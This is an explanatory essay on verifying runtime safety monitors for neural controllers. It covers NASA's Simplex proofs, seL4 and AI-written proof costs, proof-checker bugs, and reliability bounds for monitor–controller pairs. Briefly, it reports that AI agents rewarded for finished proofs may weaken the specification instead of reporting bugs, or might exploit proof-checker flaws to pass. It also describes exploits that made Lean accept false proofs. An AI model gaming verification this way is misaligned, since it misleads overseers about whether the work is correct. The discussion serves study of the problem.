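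They therefore added a reachability analysis that checked for collisions with obstacles or the edge of the track over a short period ahead. When only the route check failed, the network kept control. When the collision check failed, a fallback controller took over and steered towards a state that passed both checks. In the simulator, the car followed its route safely. This design reduced interventions, but while the route check was failing, the car was guaranteed to be safe only for the short period the analysis covered, rather than indefinitely.

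### NASA's proof for black-box controllers

Each new machine would seem to need its own proof that the monitor, the backup controller and the untrusted controller work together. A group at NASA's Langley Research Center has proved the common part once. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, express the Simplex architecture as a hybrid program in PVS, and prove that the whole system is always safe if three conditions hold:

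1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's check passes or the backup controller can keep the system safe from there.
2. Whenever the untrusted controller runs under the monitor, the system stays safe, and it ends in a state where either the check passes or the backup controller can take over successfully.
3. From any state that meets the takeover condition, the backup controller keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

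For the braking car, the takeover condition is that the margin is above zero. The proof for when the network is in control uses the calculation of how far the margin can shrink between checks. The proof for the backup controller relies on the fact that full braking never shrinks the margin.

In PVS, a proof can include a component without defining what it does, so the untrusted controller can remain a black box. In the team's braking example, a vehicle starts at rest and must stop a set distance short of a wall. The proof uses only two facts about the untrusted controller, that it accelerates the vehicle and that this acceleration never exceeds A. The brakes slow the vehicle at a rate equal to the maximum acceleration, so it may need as much room to stop as it took to gain speed. The monitor therefore has to switch to the brakes before the vehicle is halfway, early enough to allow for movement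 between checks. The researchers discovered the necessary limit on the time between checks while working on the proof.

In a second paper, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, apply the framework to drones and add a rule for giving control back to the untrusted controller. In one case, two drones fly towards each other, each at a speed of up to V, and must stay more than a distance D apart, either forwards or sideways. The backup controller moves one drone sideways with acceleration A, which takes √(2D/A) seconds to open a gap of D. Meanwhile the drones approach each other at up to 2V. If checks come at most τ seconds apart, the untrusted controller may stay in charge only while the forward gap is more than

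D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

With D = 20 metres, V = 10 metres per second, A = 5 metres per second squared and τ = 0.1 seconds, that is about 79 metres. As in the braking rule, the monitor has to allow for both the backup manoeuvre and the delay before the next check.

In another case, one drone follows another, and the proof again exposed a timing requirement. The time between checks must not exceed the time the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. A requirement like this affects which sensors and processors a designer can use, so it helps to find it before building the machine.

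Both papers prove properties of models, so an engineer would still have to show that the code on a real drone performs the modeled check. The team leaves aside the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in industry.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

For most of the field's history, fully verifying real software took so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. The best-known project that did is seL4, a *microkernel*, or small operating-system core that keeps other programs separate from each other. A machine that runs a monitor and a neural network on one computer depends on this separation. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger result than proving that it has no runtime errors.

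*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying a kernel of 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Langley cites the team's retrospective, which found that proving took about ten times as long as designing and implementing the kernel.

At seL4's rates, a 200-line braking monitor would need around 4,600 lines of proof and half a person-year of work. This estimate is rough because a kernel is more intricate than a monitor and the seL4 figures do not include any physics. The amount of work may explain why engineers who want proofs keep monitors small.

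A proof about C code applies to the running machine only if the compiler translates the code correctly. CompCert, a C compiler that dates from 2005, removes this doubt. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification because it showed that people could prove a realistic C compiler correct, including its optimizations. The proof, written in Rocq, has eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's article. Engineers can use CompCert for any number of programs without repeating that work.

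### How AI changed the cost in 2026

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a machine can check the result. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Langley adds that once the statement to be proved is right, the contents of the proof hardly matter, except that people may have to adapt the proof when the code changes, and a very complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory.

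At first, the models needed close supervision. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, completed many complex proof steps on its own but needed an expert to manage the project.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a far larger effort, carried out with the company Theorem. It started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries, and each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of the tests into a formal specification, which requires the program to finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes.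 Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and that the work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. A binary of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Since one line of C usually becomes several instructions, these proofs are much longer than seL4's relative to the code they cover, but they took less human labour. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

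Freedom from crashes is a weaker property than the one the seL4 team proved, and is similar to what Astrée establishes for flight-control code. But Anthropic also applied the method to stronger properties. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format matches the format's published standard.

The no-crash proofs apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and they assume a single thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. They do not cover faulty hardware or libraries that a program loads while running, and Anthropic could not prove some of its targets. Most of these limits would matter little for a braking monitor, which can run as one thread, takes in a few numbers at a time and needs no outside libraries. The processor could matter more, because the proofs do not apply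 to a car with a different kind of chip.

Work is also under way on x86, the processor design in most desktop computers and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process on x86. The work combined leading AI models with expert guidance. Proofs about machine code hold whether or not the compiler is correct, so they also avoid the problem that CompCert solved.

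A different approach is to translate a program into a proof language and reason about the translation. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy functions line by line from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. By November the translation had 613,318 lines and 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and 4,071 functions had passed a review by a second agent. The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Lean checks only the copies, so the evidence that they match the original C comes from tests that compare each copy with the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. If those tests miss a copying mistake, a theorem proved about the copy might not hold for the original function.

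Conventional software tools can also do the translating. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes how the company uses two such tools, hax and aeneas, to translate cryptography libraries from Rust into Lean. The company aims to prove that the code in use matches abstract mathematical specifications. The same method could apply to a monitor written in Rust.

All these projects concern software that processes data. A proof about a monitor must also cover the machine's motion, as KeYmaera X and NASA's framework do, and there is no existing test suite to derive that part of the specification from. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. The value of b in the braking rule is one such assumption.

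## What can still be wrong after the proof, and how much the monitor adds

A machine-checked proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. For the braking monitor, engineers assume that the specification describes safe behaviour, that the model of the car and the road is accurate, and that the surrounding unverified code, the compiler, the processor and the proof checker all work correctly. Each of these assumptions has failed in some real system. Engineers can express the remaining doubt as a probability and use it to calculate how much a monitor adds to the safety of the network it checks.

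### Wrong specifications and wrong models of the world

The Boeing 737 MAX carried software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the aircraft's nose down to counter a tendency to pitch up. According to Fortune (2020), a single failed sensor wrongly triggered MCAS in both fatal crashes, and it repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had intended MCAS to act on one sensor. Business Jet Traveler, reporting on the investigation by the US House of Representatives, says Boeing assumed pilots could overcome any malfunction, although most knew little about the system. Yet in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous activation.

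A proof that the code followed this design would have shown that one bad sensor could push the nose down. The remedy was to change the requirement. According to KSL's *US House report*, the Federal Aviation Administration insisted that MCAS receive data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, so the specification was not the only fault.

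A monitor can also correctly implement a specification that looks sensible but rests on a false assumption about the world. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an American Airlines flight in May 1997 on which a monitor checked one of the aircraft's data links for faults. Its designers had specified that any roll rate above 40 degrees per second was physically implausible and should be treated as a data fault. The aircraft really did roll that fast during a series of stalls, so the monitor reset the data link, and the main instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

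A braking monitor could fail in the same way if its designers assumed that real obstacles come into view gradually, and so programmed it to ignore any obstacle that appeared suddenly at close range. It would then ignore a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

### Unverified code, compilers and processors

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified programs that coordinate work across several computers. They found 16 bugs, many of them serious, including some that crashed servers. A message to a system-safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), quotes their finding that all the bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools, or the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program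 to the rest of the machine. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none.

The proofs therefore held for what they covered, but the users' servers still crashed. The MIT course notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a verified program usually relies on an unverified operating system, for instance to send data over a network, and that the proof may rest on wrong assumptions about that operating system. The braking monitor depends on the code that delivers its sensor readings. If that code supplied distances in feet and the monitor read them as metres, every obstacle would seem more than three times as far away as it was.

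Customers can find it hard to tell which parts of a product are verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptography libraries that have verified parts. CE Labs, which makes the libraries, replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Whoever is right, anyone who installs a whole library also runs its unverified parts.

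The compiler must also translate the program correctly into machine instructions. It usually adds supporting code, called a *runtime*, to every program it builds. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a fault in a runtime function that Lean programs use to cut up text. The security company exploited the fault to make Lean mark a nonsensical proof as correct. The fault was outside Lean's kernel and was present in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

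Proofs about machine code, like the one Leip presents, don't rely on the compiler being correct, but they still assume that the processor works as its manual describes. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. An error of this kind could affect the braking rule, which contains a division. Parts can also wear out or break, but Littlewood and Rushby leave such failures out of their analysis because they expect them to be rarer than design failures and think engineers understand them better.

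### A false proof that passed two checkers

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was wrong.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to the way Lean's kernel handled data types defined inside other data types. It failed to check certain arguments that seemed to play no part in the result. By putting a malformed expression there, someone could get the kernel to accept a proof of "false", and in ordinary logic anything at all follows from a false statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a short version of the exploit.

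Lean users can guard against kernel bugs by running a proof through a second, independently written checker. Here the main one, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof, because the version in use had an unrelated bug that let it through. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several. An OpenAI researcher, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But the Lean language reference records another kernel bug that led to a bogus proof, which nanoda also accepted. A second checker evidently helps, but it is not fully independent of the first.

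Lean's developers have since verified a checker. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) introduces con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but the compiler and runtime could still contain bugs. Breitner therefore also had AI translate con-leche into Rust, since the same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

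For a braking monitor, the proof checker is probably the least worrying source of error. To trigger the Collatz bug, someone had to bypass Lean's normal interface, which would have rejected the definitions involved, and send them directly to the kernel. An engineer writing an ordinary proof is unlikely to do that by accident. An AI agent under pressure to deliver a proof might do it on purpose, but Breitner has not yet seen one try without being asked to.

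### Why cheaper proofs move the effort to specifications

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people wanted, because that exists only in their heads or in ordinary prose. Once AI can write proofs in days that used to take experts years, most of the work left for people will be writing the specification and making sure it is right.

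A small mistake can make a formal statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed. A mathematician who knows Lean could spot the mistake by reading the statement, and any attempt to prove it would fail.

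Slips that make a proof easier are worse. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to translate the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise could never be true and the false statement became provable. A specification of the braking monitor would have the same defect if someone swapped two limits and required the guaranteed braking to be at least 9 and at most 3 metres per second squared. A prover could then show that the car never hits anything, and also that the monitor never needs to brake.

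An easy remedy for this kind of error is to exhibit one realistic situation that meets all the preconditions. Other errors are harder to catch. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's basic checks 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. They also cite a test in which leading AI models wrote formal models of real software. The syntax was nearly always right, but the formal models conformed to the actual code only around 46% of the time. When asked to model one program, Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the algorithm the program was based on. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of reporting a bug.

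People can review a specification only if it is short enough to read. Xena's post describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups in which about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of those definitions. The braking rule, by contrast, fits on one line, with a few limits on speed, braking and timing. Someone who knows about tyres would have to judge whether those limits hold on a wet road.

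### The chance that both the controller and the monitor fail

Suppose a car can avoid a collision if either its neural controller (A) brakes in time or its monitor and backup controller (together, B) intervene. A *demand* is an occasion on which the car must brake to avoid a collision. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) of A is the chance that it fails on a demand picked at random from those the car will meet.

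Littlewood and Rushby describe B by a different number, the *probability of not being perfect* (pnp). "Perfect" here means that B would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran. It may still have cosmetic faults or depart from some detailed requirement. Their result is that the chance of both failing on the same demand is at most pfd × pnp. The derivation is short:

1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so A and B can fail together only when B is imperfect.
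2. An imperfect B might still work on most demands. To be safe, assume that it fails every time A does. The chance that both fail is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it, and does not change from one demand to the next. Knowing the answer therefore gives no help in predicting whether A will fail on this particular demand.
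4. The two events are independent, so the chance that both occur is the product of their separate chances, pfd × pnp.

Suppose the network fails to brake on 1 demand in 1,000, and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault that matters. The car then fails on at most 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 of demands. To show a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand with 99% confidence, engineers need about 4,600 realistic test demands without a failure. To show 1 in 100,000 by testing alone, they would need about 460,000.

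The 10⁻⁵ figure is an average over two possibilities, that the monitor is perfect and that it has a fault. Every car of one model runs the same monitor software, so either all the monitors are perfect and the cars never fail in this way, or all of them share the fault and the cars may fail on as many as one demand in 1,000. The average is a fair basis for deciding whether to release the car, but it is not the failure rate to expect on the road.

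Littlewood developed the idea after helping to assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main shutdown system had to reach a pfd of 10⁻³ and ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was perfect. The secondary system was hard-wired and far simpler. For equipment that runs continuously, a failure rate replaces the pfd. If the neural controller broke the safety rule once in 10,000 hours and the monitor had a pnp of 10⁻³, unsafe failures would occur at no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour, ignoring anything that could disable both at once.

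### Why two reliable components do not multiply

Multiplying the pfds of two ordinary controllers can underestimate how often both fail, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each controller independently fails on a tenth of those, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each then has a pfd of 10⁻³. The chance that both fail on a hard demand is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so both fail on 10⁻⁴ of all demands, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ that multiplying their pfds gives.

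In general, the pfd of the pair is pfd_A × pfd_B plus the covariance of the two difficulty functions, which measures how far the demands that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Assessors rarely know this covariance. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task and the programs tended to fail together. A second program still helped on average. Teams that use very different methods could in theory produce programs that fail together less often than independent ones would, if what one team finds hard the other finds easy, but nobody could be sure of having achieved this.

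Hard demands do not invalidate the pfd × pnp result, because step 2 already assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor fails on every demand where the network fails.

### Correlated doubts

The derivation treats pfd and pnp as known numbers. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If the network fails in tests, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the hazard, and so trust the monitor less.

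For example, suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood the hazard well or badly. If they understood it well, the pfd and pnp are both practically zero. If they understood it badly, the pfd is 2 × 10⁻³ and the pnp is 2 × 10⁻². The averages are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², and their product is 10⁻⁵. But the average of the product is half of 4 × 10⁻⁵, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is twice as high.

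Littlewood and Rushby reply that such links can come only from something the two components share, such as a sensor or a misunderstood requirement. They propose assigning a probability C to the existence of a shared fault and assuming that the whole system certainly fails if there is one. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × pfd × pnp. With C = 10⁻⁵, the bound for the earlier case is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

This protects the argument but limits how low the total can go. Improving both the pfd and the pnp to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay just above 10⁻⁵ because of C. British nuclear assessors do not accept claims below 10⁻⁵ for shared faults. Littlewood and Rushby think a lower figure can be justified for a monitor, because it checks a different kind of property from the one the controller is built to achieve, and engineers can examine the few parts the two share.

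In February 2005, a single mistaken idea of what made a computer "healthy" disabled both the fuel pumping and the low-fuel warning on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Two engines stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed.

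### Where a value for pnp comes from

Littlewood and Rushby interpret pnp as a frequency, the share of imperfect programs among all those that similar teams might write for this task by the same process. Testing one monitor cannot measure that share, because the monitor either has a critical fault or does not. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for simple, thoroughly analysed software, and point to the good record of software developed to the strictest aviation standard. They also admit that assessors had no experience of estimating pnp, because the idea was new.

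The pnp has to cover the whole component, including the unverified parts at its edges. A proof that the monitor's code meets its specification is good evidence for a low pnp, but the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found show why it cannot reduce the pnp to zero. A single critical failure, in testing or in service, would prove the monitor imperfect and so refute the claim of a low pnp, though not necessarily a claim of a low pfd. Littlewood and Rushby would then require the monitor's developers to replace it entirely.

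### Interventions that nobody needed

A monitor adds a new risk, because it can act when it should not. If it brakes fully on a clear motorway, the car behind may crash into this one. The product pfd × pnp does not include such events, and a faulty monitor could cause them at any time, not only in the rare moments when the car has to brake.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate this risk separately. The rate of unneeded interventions due to faults is at most the chance that the monitor has such a fault, multiplied by how often the fault would cause interventions. If an unneeded intervention is dangerous, they suggest this product may have to be around 10⁻⁶. A pnp of 10⁻³ for these faults would be enough if testing also showed that a faulty monitor would intervene at a rate of at most 10⁻³. When an intervention only lights a warning lamp, as it could in the A340's fuel system, much higher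 values are acceptable.

### Monitors that are almost perfect

A monitor that goes through long testing without a failure may be perfect, or it may have faults that are extremely rare, and no amount of testing can establish which. In the most pessimistic analysis, even infinitely many successful tests do not increase confidence that the monitor is perfect.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, avoid this by asking for less. They call a component *quasi-perfect* if its pfd is at most some tiny number ε, chosen so that it will probably never fail in its working life. A reactor shutdown system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of getting through all 100 if ε is about 10⁻⁴. If p is the chance that the monitor is not even quasi-perfect, the chance that both components fail on a demand is at most

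ε(1 − p) + pfd × p.

The first term covers a quasi-perfect monitor, which fails on at most a fraction ε of demands. The second is the earlier product of the pfd and p. With ε = 10⁻⁷, a pfd of 10⁻³ and p = 10⁻², the bound is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, so the weaker requirement raises it by only about 1%.

In return, testing can now raise confidence, though slowly. In one of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, ε is one in a million and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor is strictly perfect. The bound on p falls from about 10% after one successful demand to 4.7% after 1,000 and 2.5% after 100,000. It becomes negligible, at about one in a million, only after ten million successful demands. A monitor with a pfd just above ε would probably pass 100,000 tests, so passing them does little to rule out such a pfd.

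Zhao and colleagues also show the effect of partial confidence. If an assessor is 95% confident that the network's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that p is below 10⁻², the average chance of system failure is about 5% in the worst case, because the remaining doubt might correspond to a system that always fails. If the assessor is also certain that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻³ and p no worse than 10⁻¹, the bound drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so certainty about modest limits can matter more than high confidence in much stricter ones.

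### How prior confidence makes test hours count for more

Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, the beliefs held before seeing the evidence, and updates it as evidence comes in. A full prior for a monitor would assign a probability to every possible value of its probability of failure on demand (pfd), which hardly anyone can do honestly. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor supplies only one or two numbers, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the most pessimistic result.

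Suppose the proof and other analysis justify 95% confidence that the monitor is perfect, and it then handles 10,000 realistic test demands without failing. If the monitor is imperfect, it could have any pfd. A high pfd would almost certainly have caused a failure during the tests, and a very low one would do little harm, so the worst case lies in between, at a pfd of about one in 10,000. A monitor with that pfd has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, so passing them lowers the probability that the monitor is imperfect from 5% to about 1.9%. Multiplying this probability by the pfd of one in 10,000 gives an average pfd of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶.

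Neither kind of evidence could achieve this alone. With the 95% confidence that the monitor is fault-free but no tests, the worst case is that a faulty monitor always fails, which gives an average pfd of 5%. With the tests but no prior confidence, treating every pfd as equally plausible beforehand, the average is about 10⁻⁴. Combining the two gives a pfd about 50 times lower than the tests alone.

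The difference is even larger over long periods. After the same 10,000 demands, the chance of surviving 100,000 more is at least 96%, compared with about 9% without the prior confidence. Most of that 96% comes from the prior 95% confidence that the monitor is perfect, because a perfect monitor survives any number of demands. The prediction is therefore unreliable if the 95% was only a hopeful guess.

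The method also gives a more conservative estimate for two ordinary controllers. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider a pair with a pfd of 10⁻³ each and an assessor who is 90% confident that they fail together no more often than they would by chance. Before any testing, the worst-case pfd for the pair is about 10⁻⁴. After 2,000 demands without a failure of the pair, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, still some 20 times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the two pfds.

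## Why code analysis says little about a learned component

Engineers can justify high confidence in a braking monitor before it goes into a car, because they can read its code and prove things about it. A neural controller also has source code, and the same tools can analyse it, but the results reveal little about whether the car will brake in time. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The source code of a neural network is a short, generic loop of multiplications and additions, and the network's behaviour lies in its weights.
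2. Analysing this code can therefore show that it does not crash, finishes on time and computes the formula that the weights define. It cannot show that the formula is the right one.
3. Conventional assurance connects each piece of code to a requirement, and no weight connects to one.
4. When a network has to recognise things in images, there is often no exact specification for anyone to prove.

### A short loop and a table of weights

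The program that runs a simple network fits in a few lines because it only computes max(0, Wx + b) for one layer after another. Each weighted sum in a layer belongs to a *unit*. A network that steers a car and one that reads handwriting can share this program and differ only in the numbers it loads from a file. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) states more generally that a learned component gets its behaviour from data, rather than from instructions as a classical component does.

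Consider a network with a single unit, whose inputs are the speed v and the distance d to the nearest obstacle. The car brakes fully whenever the output is above zero. With one set of weights, the network computes max(0, 4v − d). At 20 metres per second, it brakes at any distance under 80 metres, and a car with guaranteed braking of 5 metres per second squared needs only 40 metres to stop. With another set of weights, the network computes max(0, 50 − d), which ignores speed. It still stops the car in time at 20 metres per second, but at 30 the car needs 90 metres to stop and the network starts braking at 50.

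The two networks run on identical source code, so any analysis that looks only at the code must produce the same result for both.

*Structural coverage*, a measure of how much of a program the tests have executed, has the same limitation. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to measure it. For the most critical software, the tests must execute every statement, take every branch both ways, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Coverage is informative for conventional code because the branches correspond to cases that a programmer chose to treat differently. If a monitor has a branch that brakes at once above 60 metres per second, and no test exceeds that speed, the coverage report shows that the branch was never taken.

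The one-unit network makes a single decision, whether Wx + b is negative. Two tests at 20 metres per second, one with an obstacle at 30 metres and one with an obstacle at 100 metres, exercise both outcomes. Both networks pass by braking in the first test and driving on in the second. The two tests give complete coverage by the strictest criterion, but one of the networks will still crash the car at 30 metres per second.

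A larger network needs even fewer tests, because a single input usually makes this value positive for some units and negative for others. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can achieve 100% coverage. Counting units instead of branches would require the tests to switch every unit both on and off, but this would not expose the network that ignores speed either, because the same two tests already switch every unit both ways.

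The line between code and weights is arbitrary in the sense that a programmer could write every weight into the program as a constant and unroll the loop into millions of lines. The source code would then contain the whole behaviour, so analysing code and weights together could in principle establish much more than analysing the code alone. But the unrolled program would still lack the structure that makes ordinary code readable. With 1,000 units that can each be on or off, it could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) paths, none of which a programmer chose for a reason.

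### What verified inference code is worth

The code that runs a trained network, called *inference code*, has the simple structure that makes flight-control code easy to analyse. It also does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, so on a simple processor the bound on its execution time can be tight. An analyser can rule out overflow if it has the weights and the input ranges. For example, with v in [0, 70] and d in [0, 200], 4v − d stays in [−200, 280].

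A formal proof can go further and show that the code computes the formula that the weights define. This helps because engineers usually train and test a network on powerful computers and then run it on a much smaller one. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the two can introduce subtle discrepancies. Rounding is one cause. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A chip that adds the same products in a different order can therefore produce a different total, and if the total is near zero, the difference could change the output from "brake" to "drive on".

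If the car's computer runs a slightly different function from the one that engineers tested, their test results may not apply to the car. Verified inference code prevents this mismatch, as well as failures from crashes and missed deadlines. It also makes the network's output repeatable. A network whose weights no longer change gives the same output for the same input as long as the code fixes the order of the arithmetic. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a European standards group's page on AI in aviation, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Training usually does involve chance, but running a trained network this way does not.

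The reply that verified inference code has value of its own is correct, but it does not refute the second premise. Such a proof shows that the output equals max(0, Wx + b) for whatever weights W and offsets b the program loads. Both one-unit networks satisfy this condition, so the proof does not distinguish between them.

### Where the trace to requirements breaks

DO-178C requires links from the aircraft's requirements, through increasingly detailed requirements, to the source code and the tests. A reviewer can follow these links in either direction. For the rule that the car must always be able to stop, the reviewer should find the line that compares d with v²/(2b). The reviewer should also be able to trace any line back to the requirement it serves, and has reason to investigate a line that serves none.

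Suppose the reviewer instead picks one weight out of a million, with value 0.0372. Changing it would slightly alter the output for many inputs, and nobody could say which requirement it helps meet or why it is not 0.0373.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing a standard for learned components in aviation, places the break in traceability at the detailed design. People write the detailed design of conventional software for other people to read, but the training procedure produces a learned component's design, which does not trace directly to the function's purpose. The inference code still traces to that design, since it multiplies the weights it is supposed to multiply.

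One alternative is to trace the network to its training data. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, argue that the data in effect encode the requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that asks developers to document the whole process, from collecting raw data to producing the finished model. If a network fails, engineers can then look for the cause in the data.

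But an example specifies the right output for one input, while a requirement covers every input of a certain kind. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that can separate a trained network from the function its designers wanted, and each could affect the braking network:

- *Approximation error* arises when no choice of weights gives the right function. A single unit cannot reproduce v²/(2b), because it can only add multiples of its inputs.
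- *Estimation error* arises because the examples are only a sample. If every recording came from a car travelling at 20 metres per second, max(0, 50 − d) could fit them all.
- *Optimisation error* arises when training settles on weights that are not the best available, even for the examples it had.

None of these is a bug in the code, and a perfect record of where the data came from would not remove them.

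### No formula for a pedestrian

Engineers can write requirements for the braking rule because its inputs are a speed and a distance. A network that finds pedestrians in 1,920 by 1,080 colour images takes about 6.2 million numbers as input, and a specification would have to define which combinations of those numbers represent an image with a pedestrian in it.

Simple definitions fail. "An upright shape with a head and two legs" leaves out a wheelchair user and a child crouching to pick up a ball, and it includes a life-size picture of a person in a bus stop advertisement. People recognise all these cases without being able to state the rule they use, which is largely why engineers use machine learning for such tasks. They collect images, ask people to label them, and treat the labels as correct. To use a prover, they would need a formula that also covers images nobody has labelled.

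An engineer could define the set indirectly, as all the images a certain camera would produce of scenes with a pedestrian. That requires a mathematical model of the camera, the lighting, and every kind of person and clothing. A proof would then hold for the modelled images, and someone would have to judge whether real images resemble them closely enough. The difficulty also affects monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that it is hard to build a guard for a self-driving car without using machine learning to perceive other vehicles.

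Engineers may not need a learned component where experts can state the rules. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes DAISY, a prototype that helps hospital staff assess emergency patients. It applies rules that clinicians specified, so staff can examine how it reached a suggestion. Farrell and colleagues write that systems built on explicit rules are often easier to verify, but learned systems typically scale better to complicated tasks.

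### Interpretability and partial specifications

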